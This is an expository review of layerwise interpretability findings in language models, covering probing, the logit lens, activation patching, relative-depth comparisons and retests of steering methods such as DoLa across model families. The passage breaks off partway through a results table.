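# Layerwise interpretability findings from a few language models: how far they depend on the model family, and what they show about other models

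## Layers, model families and the kinds of claim made about them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it consists mostly of a stack of layers. Many interpretability results are layerwise findings, which are claims about where in the layers something is present, computed or causally effective. For example, researchers report that information about grammar is strongest in the middle layers, or that changing one early layer changes the model's answer. The evidence usually comes from one, two or three models, but the claims are often about language models in general. How far the findings apply to other models depends on how much models differ and on exactly what is claimed.

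### Layers and the residual stream

Most present-day language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running sum as the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and its feedforward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. For one position in the text, the vector that leaves layer *l* is

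vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feedforward output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

Models differ in which text the attention block can use at each position. Causal models, such as GPT, use only the text before that position and are trained to predict the next token. Bidirectional models, such as BERT (released by Google in 2018), use the text on both sides and are trained to fill in hidden words.

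Every layer adds to vectors of the same length, so a researcher can take the same measurement at any layer. A layer profile is a quantity measured at every layer of one model and viewed as a curve over depth.

### Three ways to measure a layer

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from the activations at one layer. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, here the vectors in the residual stream. To probe for parts of speech, the researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the vectors from layer 5, trains the classifier on most of them and scores it on the rest. Repeating this at every other layer shows how accuracy varies across the model. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation between the activations and the labels, but doesn't prove that the model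 uses the information. They also stress that the classifier may learn the task by itself, so researchers often compare it with a second probe trained on randomised labels.

The logit lens needs no training. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last, multiplying that layer's vector by the model's output matrix to get a ranked list of guesses for the next token. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech, then better guesses, and the distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer. A profile here can be the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model finally predicts. In one example, the text contained the phrase "when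 people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. GPT-2 completed the repetition correctly, but "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers. The network must have carried the word in some form that the lens did not display, and nostalgebraist warned that the method gives only a partial view.

Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher stores an activation from one prompt and inserts it in the same place while the model processes another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy", but inserting an activation from "Paris is in" changes the completion to "France". The size of the change in the output is the score for that layer, and patching each layer in turn shows how the causal effect varies across layers. Some researchers instead insert an average over many prompts, zeros, or random noise. Zeros and noise can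 push the model outside its normal range of activations, which makes the result harder to trust. Later components sometimes compensate for the change, which makes the measured effect too small.

The three profiles of a single model can peak at different layers. A property may be easy to decode at layer 5, have its largest causal effect at layer 12 and show up in the vocabulary only at layer 40. Two studies may therefore disagree about where a model handles something only because they used different methods.

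### From a curve to one number

To compare models, researchers usually shrink a profile to a single number. The simplest choice is the peak layer, the one with the highest score. Another is the centre of gravity, the sum of layer times score divided by the sum of scores. Take a toy model of four layers with scores 1, 3, 4 and 2. The peak is layer 3. The centre of gravity is

(1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 4×2) / (1 + 3 + 4 + 2) = 27 / 10 = 2.7.

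A layer's relative depth is its position divided by the number of layers, and runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The toy model's peak is at 0.75 and its centre of gravity is at 0.675.

Both numbers lose information. Scores of 3, 1, 2 and 4 also have their centre of gravity at 2.7, although that curve dips where the first one rises. The centre of gravity also depends on where zero is set. If every score in the first example were 10 points higher, as can happen when accuracies include many lucky guesses, the centre would move from 2.7 to 2.54, close to the midpoint of the stack, even though the curve would have the same shape.

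*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) shows the same sensitivity in a real model. Tenney and colleagues summarised a set of probing tasks in two ways. First, they trained a probe on a mix of all layers with learned weights, and used those weights to calculate an average layer number, the centre of gravity. Second, they trained a series of probes, starting with the input embeddings alone and adding one layer at a time, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. The average layer number weighted by these improvements is the expected layer. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the improvements were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the gap to easy examples, because shallow cues settle many cases early and the hard ones are resolved much later.

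The order of the tasks, however, did not change with the metric. Part-of-speech information came first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth as in BERT-large. This supports comparing models by relative depth, but the evidence comes from two models that share a design and training data. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and left open whether the trends hold beyond BERT.

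### Instances, families and rosters

"A model" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance as a particular combination of architecture, initial parameters and training data. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They start from random values, so two training runs that differ only in the random seed produce two instances. Trott's experiment used four sizes of Pythia, a suite of open models made for research, with nine seeds of each size. Many papers would treat these 36 instances as four models.

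A model family is a group of models that one developer has released under one line, usually with a shared architecture, training data and training recipe. BERT-base and BERT-large belong to one family and the Pythia models to another. Some papers draw the boundaries differently. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) counts RoBERTa as a separate family from BERT, reasonably, since RoBERTa's developers used ten times as much text, a larger vocabulary and only one of BERT's two training tasks. It also counts DistilBERT separately, a model with half as many layers as BERT that was trained to reproduce BERT's outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term much more broadly and puts all BERT-based text models in one family. A study of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT therefore covers three families by the classification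 in *Life after BERT*, but only one by that in *Open Problems*.

A study's roster is the full list of models it names as its subjects. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which reproduces earlier work on how language models handle facts and counterfactuals, has a typical roster, with one model from each of three families. GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B come from the original study, and the reproduction added Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the results generalise.

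### Five forms of claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the computations a network actually performs. Trott distinguishes research that describes a single case from research that seeks generalisations, and places most mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Five kinds of general claim recur in the literature.

- *This model does X.* In BERT-large, part-of-speech information is available at earlier layers than coreference. Tenney and colleagues measured exactly that, and the claim extends to no other model.
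- *Some model does X.* From the same measurements Tenney and colleagues concluded that deep language models can represent the kinds of grammatical and semantic abstraction that linguists had long assumed to be necessary. One example is enough for a claim about what is possible.
- *All models do X.* The universality hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open questions, states that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network represents, and a circuit is a group of components that perform a task together.
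- *Most models do X, or models do it on average.* Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, examined 56 probing studies and found that the middle layers were the most common location of the strongest syntactic information.
- *Models with property P do X.* In Trott's experiment, larger Pythia models developed attention to the immediately preceding token earlier in training than smaller ones, and more strongly. The property here is size, and X is a matter of timing. The layer at which this attention appeared varied considerably more.

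Published sentences often don't specify which kind of claim they make. "Language models encode syntax in their middle layers" could be a claim about all models, most models, or an average. Each needs different evidence, and a model that behaves otherwise weakens each to a different degree. A claim can also be true of the average but false of most models. If half of a group of models peak at relative depth 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, the average peak is 0.5, though no model peaks there. The tally by Graichen and colleagues is further limited because it counts studies. Several of the 56 may have probed the same model, so "most studies" does not necessarily mean "most models".

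A claim about every model in a study is also much weaker than a claim about all models. In 2022, Lialin and colleagues reported that none of their 29 models could answer compositional questions, such as which of three people is the oldest, without training on the task. They took this to suggest that models could not learn the skill from the training objectives then in use. The claim about the 29 models can be checked, and the detailed results qualify it slightly, since two of the smaller versions of T5 beat the baseline on one such task by a small margin. The broader claim covers every model that anyone might train with those objectives, but the largest model they tested had 2.8 billion parameters because their hardware could not handle an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point to evidence that many capabilities appear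 only in the largest models.

### Why rosters are small

Few of these studies could have measured a large number of models. Layerwise work needs a model's activations, but the developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights secret, and their APIs return text without the intermediate activations. Outside researchers are therefore restricted to models with open weights, many of which are expensive to run. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to 70 billion parameters. A model of 530 billion needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, and the researcher has to adapt the experiment to a network split across several machines.

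Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also examined 184 interpretability papers. To gauge how capable the models in each paper were, they recorded its largest open model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% had used only models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open models were available. They infer that engineering and infrastructure hold researchers back, in addition to any shortage of good models. Their remedy was a shared service that hosts large models and runs other people's experiments on them. The survey ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover later work.

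Measuring every layer multiplies the computation required. A full probing profile of a 48-layer model takes 48 probes for each property. Patching takes a separate run for each place patched, so covering every layer of the same model at every position of a 20-token prompt takes 960 runs for one pair of prompts. Ferrando and colleagues describe an approximation that estimates the importance of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. This requires far less computation, but such approximations can miss components that matter.

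Some interpretability tools also have to be trained separately for each model. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) replaced the logit lens with a version that learns a separate translation for each layer of the model under study. They had found the original unreliable, since it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM or GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo is a close relative of GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist had first shown the method to work. An unreadable logit-lens profile is thus poor evidence that a model builds up its predictions in some unusual way, because the lens itself may have failed. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large set of more interpretable features, are more demanding still. Training good ones takes so much computing power that *Interpreting Language Models Through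 Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of such methods, lists this as a barrier for academic groups.

As a result, the literature covers only a few kinds of model. In 2022 Lialin and colleagues observed that most existing analysis papers compared only one or two model families. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the "vast majority" of mechanistic interpretability research had dealt with three families, broadly defined: image models built on convolutional networks, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They called it a somewhat open question how well the findings generalise, and added that work confined to transformers cannot show which findings are specific to one kind of model.

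Graichen and colleagues quantified this for research on syntax. Their review covers 3,074 results from 337 articles published up to July 2025 and excludes encoder-decoder models such as T5. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Causal models have dominated the newer work, and Graichen and colleagues see the choice of models becoming broader. In 81% of the studies, researchers observed the models without intervening on them, so most of the evidence shows that the models contain syntactic information, not that they use it. Only 13% of the studies compared bidirectional with causal models, so anyone who wants to know whether a finding about BERT also holds for GPT-type models usually has to combine separate studies that used different data and probes.

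## When two models show the same layerwise result

Combining a study of BERT with a study of GPT-2 makes sense only if both found the same thing, but results can be the same in several ways. Suppose a probe for grammatical number peaks at layer 8 of a 12-layer model and at layer 16 of a 24-layer model. The peaks are at the same relative depth, 0.67, but at different layer numbers. The models may also have acquired the information at different points in training, or use it differently afterwards. A researcher who reports that the finding carried over has chosen one of these comparisons, often without stating which.

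### Five ways for two models to match

Trott starts with the problem of matching attention heads across models. Each head in an attention block computes its own pattern of how much every position in the text draws on other positions. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, such as layer 3, head 1. The numbering is arbitrary, and nothing makes two models with the same architecture and training data use head 1 of layer 3 for the same job. A claim about that head therefore applies to another model only if the heads can be matched by something other than their labels. Nervous systems also differ in detail from one animal to the next, so neurophysiologists match cell types by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five comparable axes for language models. The sample claims below are adapted from Trott's, with X and Y standing for any function.

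| Axis | What has to match | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job, wherever in the model the component sits | All the models studied contain heads that perform X |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the component appears | Heads that perform X appear after 2 billion tokens of training |
| Positional | The layer, as an absolute number or a relative depth | Heads that perform X sit at relative depth 0.5 |
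| Relational | The connections to other components | Heads that perform X sit in the layer just after heads that perform Y |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | Heads that perform X occupy the same region of weight space |

Induction heads match across models on most of these axes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and with similar development during training. By definition, they also work with a second kind of head, which attends to the previous token. Trott cites evidence on four axes but none on the configurational one. Trott also suggests that these heads recur because they operate on tokens, the units the model processes, and directly help predict the next one. A mechanism that researchers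 define by a human concept may have neither advantage.

Most layerwise findings are positional claims, but some are closer to relational ones, such as the order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT.

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on the simplest available case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The 36 Pythia models had 14, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size, and all had trained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens. Trott took each model at 16 checkpoints, which are saved copies from different moments in training, and ran it on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. The score of head *h* on a sentence of *n* tokens is

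R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token *i* to token *j*. If a head gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention in a four-token sentence, it scores 0.8. For each model and checkpoint, Trott then tracked the highest score that any head reached.

The timing was very regular. Strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the training run. A single smooth curve fitted to all four sizes explained 95% of the variance. On average, trajectories correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. The larger models developed this attention only slightly earlier, and their curves rose more steeply.

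The layers in which the heads formed were much less consistent. The nine seeds of the smallest model shared their architecture and training data, yet the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers gave less attention to the previous token on average, but these patterns were not very consistent. Trott concludes that the heads appear at systematic points in training but not in systematic layers.

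Trott measured the two axes in different ways, so this contrast needs some care. A correlation between two curves ignores their height. The curves of any two models that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, even if one ends much higher, so 0.95 is compatible with real differences between sizes. For position, Trott compared the layers by eye and with a regression on layer depth, which gives no figure comparable to 0.95. The positional results also changed when Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, while the developmental results stayed the same. Trott identified heads by their attention patterns alone and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

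Agreement in timing extends beyond Pythia, at least for behaviour. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models on identical text in identical order. Six were transformers, six used Mamba (a state-space architecture) and six used RWKV (a modern recurrent network). From training step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. In all 18, and in the older Pythia and GPT-2 models they also examined, predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. The study compared the models' predictions, not their layers. Mamba and RWKV don't have a transformer's attention heads, so models can pass through the same phases in the same order without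 sharing the components that interpretability researchers usually locate.

### Whether interpretability needs general claims

One could object that the whole framework is unnecessary if interpretability only describes individual models, because a finding about GPT-2 would then be complete once it was true of GPT-2. Trott agrees that this would follow, but counts interpretability among the fields that generalise, and adds that general findings would make the work far more tractable. The reply draws on a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, who worked on image models. They wrote that researchers could build a sort of periodic table of features if the same features recur in every network. Otherwise, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

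That shows why researchers would like general findings, but not that models are similar enough for findings to generalize. Olah and colleagues themselves allowed for a middle possibility, where some lessons transfer between models and others don't. The objection also still holds for an auditor who has to know where a particular deployed model handles something and has access to its weights, because the auditor can measure that model directly and ignore the others.

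If software could quickly map the circuits of every new model, researchers would not have to extrapolate from old ones. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the separate maps, and that being able to predict which models will resemble each other is itself a mark of scientific progress.

Another critic might argue that only function matters, so two models that both contain heads that do X have the same mechanism, wherever the heads are. Trott agrees that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, and compares this to evolution, which has often reached the same result by different routes. The other axes are still informative, especially when a difference in timing or position goes along with some other difference between the models. This matters for layerwise findings because two models can match perfectly on function even when the claim about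 the layer is false of one of them.

Trott also concedes that previous-token heads are simple and that four sizes of one family are a narrow test. Trott chose them deliberately, reasoning that if generalisation is possible anywhere, it should be possible here. This makes the positional result more worrying, because the layers agreed poorly even under conditions that favoured agreement. Another difficulty is that most developers release neither several seeds nor intermediate checkpoints. Trott points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions, and notes that a study of position does not need checkpoints.

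### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Claims about where in a model a property is found are more likely to hold across models when they are broad. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models with 12 to 48 layers, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, for two properties of words in six languages. These were the lemma, or dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and the inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. Not every measurement covered all the models; the English probes, for instance, covered 19.

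In every model tested, a linear classifier identified the lemma best in the earliest layers, with an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0, and did worse in deeper layers. Inflection could be identified almost equally well in every layer, with an accuracy between 0.9 and 1.0. These results have unusually wide support for a layerwise finding, because the models included bidirectional and causal designs, and both base models and versions further trained to follow instructions.

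However, how much word identity fades with depth varies widely between models and languages. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a bidirectional model, lemma accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3, while Pythia 6.9B stayed relatively accurate in its deeper layers. Accuracy for Turkish fell from 0.95 to 0.25, but accuracy for Russian fell only to between 0.6 and 0.8. The stronger claim that the last layers have largely lost the word's identity would therefore hold for DeBERTa but not for Pythia. The results also depend on the classifier. A small neural network recovered more of the lemma from late layers than the linear classifier did, which suggests that some of the information remained in a less direct form. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored only 0.65 to 0.90 on inflection and got worse with depth, so inflection accuracy stayed flat across layers only for the other two classifiers.

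Li and Subramani found that the models agreed on what the layers contain but differed in the shape of their activations. At each layer, they counted how many principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, they needed to account for a given share of the variance. In one group of models, the number declined gradually with depth, while in the other, a single component was enough in the middle layers.

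Li and Subramani (2026), published in July, has the same main title and main findings as the 2025 version. It also reports tests of steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a chosen property. In models with strongly compressed middle layers, steering worked less well in those layers, although probes there remained accurate. Two models can therefore have the same probe profile but respond differently to an intervention at the same depth. The 2025 abstract described both inflection and word identity as learned early in training, but in the 2026 version only inflection settles early, while the representation of word identity keeps changing.

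A different measure of compression gave a uniform result. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, examined multiple-choice prompts in 14 causal models from four families. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof calculated how the vectors at different token positions vary together, and summarised this as the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction *i*. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% lies along one of the four and 1% along each of the others, it is about 1.2. In all 14 models the effective rank fell to a minimum somewhere inside the stack and then rose again. Qwen and Pythia models appear in both studies, but the results don't contradict each other, because the quantities differ. Li and Subramani's concerns the components that account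 for the activations of words, and Eliasof's concerns the positions within a single prompt. "The middle layers compress" could describe either.

The averaged profiles in Eliasof use only five relative depths: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If a model's minimum fell on one of these at random, it would be inside the stack three times out of five. The probability of this happening in all of fourteen independent models is 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.0008, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck, even though models from the same family are not independent. But five depths are too few to distinguish a minimum at 0.45 from one at 0.60. Eliasof measured every layer in some further tests, and the minimum persisted when the prompt wording and the candidate answers were changed.

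### The four-stage account of inference

A more ambitious general claim divides the whole stack into stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Most middle layers could go with little harm, but losing the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four "universal" stages:

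1. In *detokenization*, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.
2. In *feature engineering*, it builds up information about the text. Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, from about the halfway point, many components jointly turn that information into candidates for the next token.
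4. In *residual sharpening*, the last layers suppress candidates and features that are no longer useful.

The models all fit this outline but differed in the details. Swapping the last two layers ruined the Pythia models' predictions but left those of the GPT-2 models largely intact. Lad and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 was more robust in general because its developers had trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. The outline fits the models despite these differences partly because it is loose. Lad and colleagues warned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently. These allowances make the outline hard to refute with a layer profile from one more model.

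The 2024 abstract described four universal stages. A year later, the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, limited the claim to the models examined, describing four stages "observed across diverse model families and sizes". Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) also described the account as a hypothesis for interpreting how computation depends on depth.

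Later work has examined the first stage more closely. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gave evidence that language models reassemble whole words from their pieces, and described how this happens across layers. Earlier studies had mostly placed the process in the early to middle layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), Busigin and Pinter used activation patching on Llama2-7B and traced the process, for English, to layer 1 alone. There, attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last piece, and the feedforward block then combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding.

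This supports the proposed function of the first stage and locates it much more precisely, but the precise location can't hold for every architecture. In Llama2, the feedforward block works on the output of the attention block in the same layer. In Pythia, as Lad and colleagues describe, the two blocks run in parallel, so the feedforward block doesn't receive what attention has just added. Early layers could still assemble words in both models, but Pythia would need at least two layers for the two steps that Busigin and Pinter place in layer 1.

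### Conditional rules in Gemma and Qwen

In *Test, then Route* (August 2026), Thavarasa and Sukumar gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. They used two models from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and translated the prompts into six languages.

To answer, a model has to test the condition and then select the word. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two steps with activation patching at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time. In the base prompt the condition is true and the answer is "dog". They took replacement activations from prompts with the rule reversed, in which the truth of the condition and the answer word come apart:

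- If the rule is reversed and the number is above 5, the condition is still true but the answer is "cat". Patching from this prompt changes the base answer only at layers that carry the answer word.
- If the rule is reversed and the number is 5 or lower, the condition is false but the answer is still "dog". Patching from this prompt changes the base answer only at layers that carry the truth value, because the base prompt's own rule then turns "false" into "cat".

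The condition peak is the layer where the second patch works best. The readout onset is the first layer where the first patch succeeds at least 90% of the time. These landmarks were as follows for the English prompts, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Condition peak | Readout onset | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 22 (0.65) | 23 (0.68) | 1 layer |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27 (0.56) | 32 (0.67) | 5 layers |
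| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 (0.64) | 30 (0.83) | 7 layers |

All three models show the same broad pattern: layers somewhat past the middle carry the truth value, and later layers carry the answer word. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a strict criterion that Thavarasa and Sukumar had fixed in advance. The models are also fairly consistent in where the condition peaks, at a relative depth of about 0.6. They differ in whether the answer word appears immediately afterwards. In all six languages, it does in Gemma-3-4B, while in Qwen3-8B six layers lie between the condition's peak and the answer word's appearance.

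The study's third landmark was the layer where changing only the number, so that truth value and answer change together, had the largest effect. In Gemma-3-4B all three landmarks fall within two layers. In Qwen3-8B with English prompts they are at layers 23, 27 and 30, but the middle one is not very meaningful. From layer 23 onwards the patch changed the answer at least 95% of the time, so the curve was nearly flat and a few test items determined where it peaked. When curves are this flat, two models can have different peak layers even though their curves are almost the same. Across the six languages, the selected layer in Qwen3-8B moved between 23 and 27. The flat curve also explains the one failure among the 18 combinations, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the rule picked layer 25 and the score there was 0.57 instead of the required 0.6. At the condition peak, Tamil passed.

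The distance between the landmarks does not consistently distinguish Gemma models from Qwen models. In Gemma-3-12B, it is 5 layers for English prompts, closer to the distance in Qwen3-8B than to the distance in the smaller Gemma. In that model, the distance also varies with the language of the prompt, from 2 layers in Chinese to 8 in Indonesian and Sinhala. Translating the prompt changes the distance about as much as switching to another model does.

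The three models also matched in function but differed in geometry. Thavarasa and Sukumar searched each model's activations for a direction that selects between two answers. In every model, the direction they found swapped "dog" and "cat" essentially every time but almost never worked for another pair, "fox" and "owl". In the Gemma models, this direction partly coincided with the one that represents the answer word (cosine similarity 0.15 to 0.39, where 1 means the same direction). In Qwen it hardly did (0.01 to 0.09).

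The pattern in these studies arises because a precise claim implies any broader claim that contains it. For example, if the condition peaks at layer 22 of 34, it also peaks in the middle third of the stack. Widening a claim therefore never reduces the number of models that fit it, and may increase it. But a broad claim gives less guidance. Someone who wants to change a model's judgement of the condition before the model selects a word has some room for error in Qwen3-8B and almost none in Gemma-3-4B, and "past the middle" doesn't convey this difference.

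### What relative depth hides

Relative depth, the usual scale for comparing models with 34, 36 and 48 layers, assumes that a deeper model is a stretched copy of a shallower one. The conditional-rule results can be used to test this assumption. Stretching Gemma-3-4B from 34 layers to the 48 of Gemma-3-12B predicts a condition peak at about layer 31 and a readout onset between layers 32 and 33. In Gemma-3-12B the onset is at layer 32, but the peak is at layer 27, four layers earlier than predicted. Stretching Gemma-3-4B to the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B correctly predicts the peak at layer 23 but misses the onset by between five and six layers. Gemma-3-4B therefore resembles Qwen3-8B in the relative depth of its peak and Gemma-3-12B in the relative depth of its onset.

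Comparing layers by relative depth also fails if a computation takes a fixed number of layers. Li and Subramani found word identity most accessible in layers 0 to 2. Layer 2 is at relative depth 0.17 in a model with 12 layers and 0.04 in one with 48. If every model finishes the computation by layer 2, relative depth makes matching models look different. If the computation instead takes a fixed fraction of the layers, layer numbers make matching models look different. Comparing two models with the same number of layers can't show which case holds, because their layers line up the same way on both scales.

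The amount of computation in a layer also varies between models. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are nearly the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, so each Pythia layer has roughly twice as many parameters. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both have 28 layers, so their layers line up exactly by relative depth, even though one model is about five times as large as the other.

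Relative depth is also coarser in models with fewer layers. Moving by one layer changes it by 0.08 in a 12-layer model and by 0.02 in a 48-layer model, so a difference of 0.05 is less than one layer in the shallow model and more than two in the deep one. Some researchers call the first layer 0, others call it 1, and some count the input embeddings as a layer, so two studies of a 12-layer model can report peaks 0.08 apart for the same result.

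## Findings from a few models that changed when more families were tested

A gap of a few layers between two models matters most to someone building a method on the finding. Many steering methods, which change a model's behaviour while it runs, rely on layers that researchers picked out in a handful of models. If those layers work differently in another family, the method should do worse there. Retesting a steering method in new families therefore also indirectly tests the layerwise finding behind it.

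Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested three such methods (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used a handful of models. The paper counts 14 families, treating generations such as Llama 1 and Llama 2 as separate. Counting each line of models once gives nine: GPT-J, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Amber and Falcon.

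### DoLa

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is meant to make a model's answers more factual. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) based it on the idea that lower layers supply grammar and plausible wording, while higher layers add facts. Their own layer measurements came from one model, the 32-layer Llama 1 7B. They applied the logit lens at every second layer and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the model's final probabilities. The difference became very small from the middle layers onwards when the next token was a function word such as "was", or a word copied from the question, but it stayed large into the last few layers when the token was part of a name or date, such as "Wole Soyinka" or "1986". They took this as a sign that the model was still adding factual knowledge in those last layers.

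The method repeats four steps for every token:

1. Compute the final layer's probabilities for the next token, and use the logit lens to get the probabilities at a set of earlier candidate layers.
2. Choose the candidate layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a fraction α of the top token's.
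4. Score each remaining token by log(final probability / earlier probability), and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the higher layers. As an invented example, suppose the final layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.4, and the earlier layer gave Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.05. The ratios are 1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, so the contrast selects Olympia, although the final layer alone would have selected Seattle.

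The main DoLa experiments used four sizes of Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. One benchmark was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. MC2 is the share of probability that the model gives to the correct options when there are several. In Llama 1 7B, DoLa raised MC1 from 0.26 to 0.32 and MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64. When the models wrote their own answers, DoLa raised their combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12 to 17 percentage points.

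In the original study, Chuang and colleagues reported results almost entirely for Llama 1. They also mentioned an improvement in MPT-7B, a model from another developer, and a failure in a small GPT-2, so Da Silva and colleagues are not quite right that the study reported results only for Llama 1. Chuang and colleagues attributed the failure to the model's small size, arguing that only large models store distinct knowledge in different layers.

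The best layer varied even within Llama 1 7B. In a simpler version of DoLa that always contrasts with the same layer, layer 10 worked best on one random sample of mathematics problems and layer 2 on another. The full method avoids this by choosing a layer for each token, but the user still has to choose the range of candidate layers. Upper layers worked better on TruthfulQA, and lower layers on FACTOR, a benchmark with longer answer options.

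The retest covered ten models. Da Silva and colleagues searched over ranges of layers and values of α for each model. They reported only the setting with the best score, and this choice favours DoLa. The table gives each score without and with DoLa. FACTOR scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
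| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
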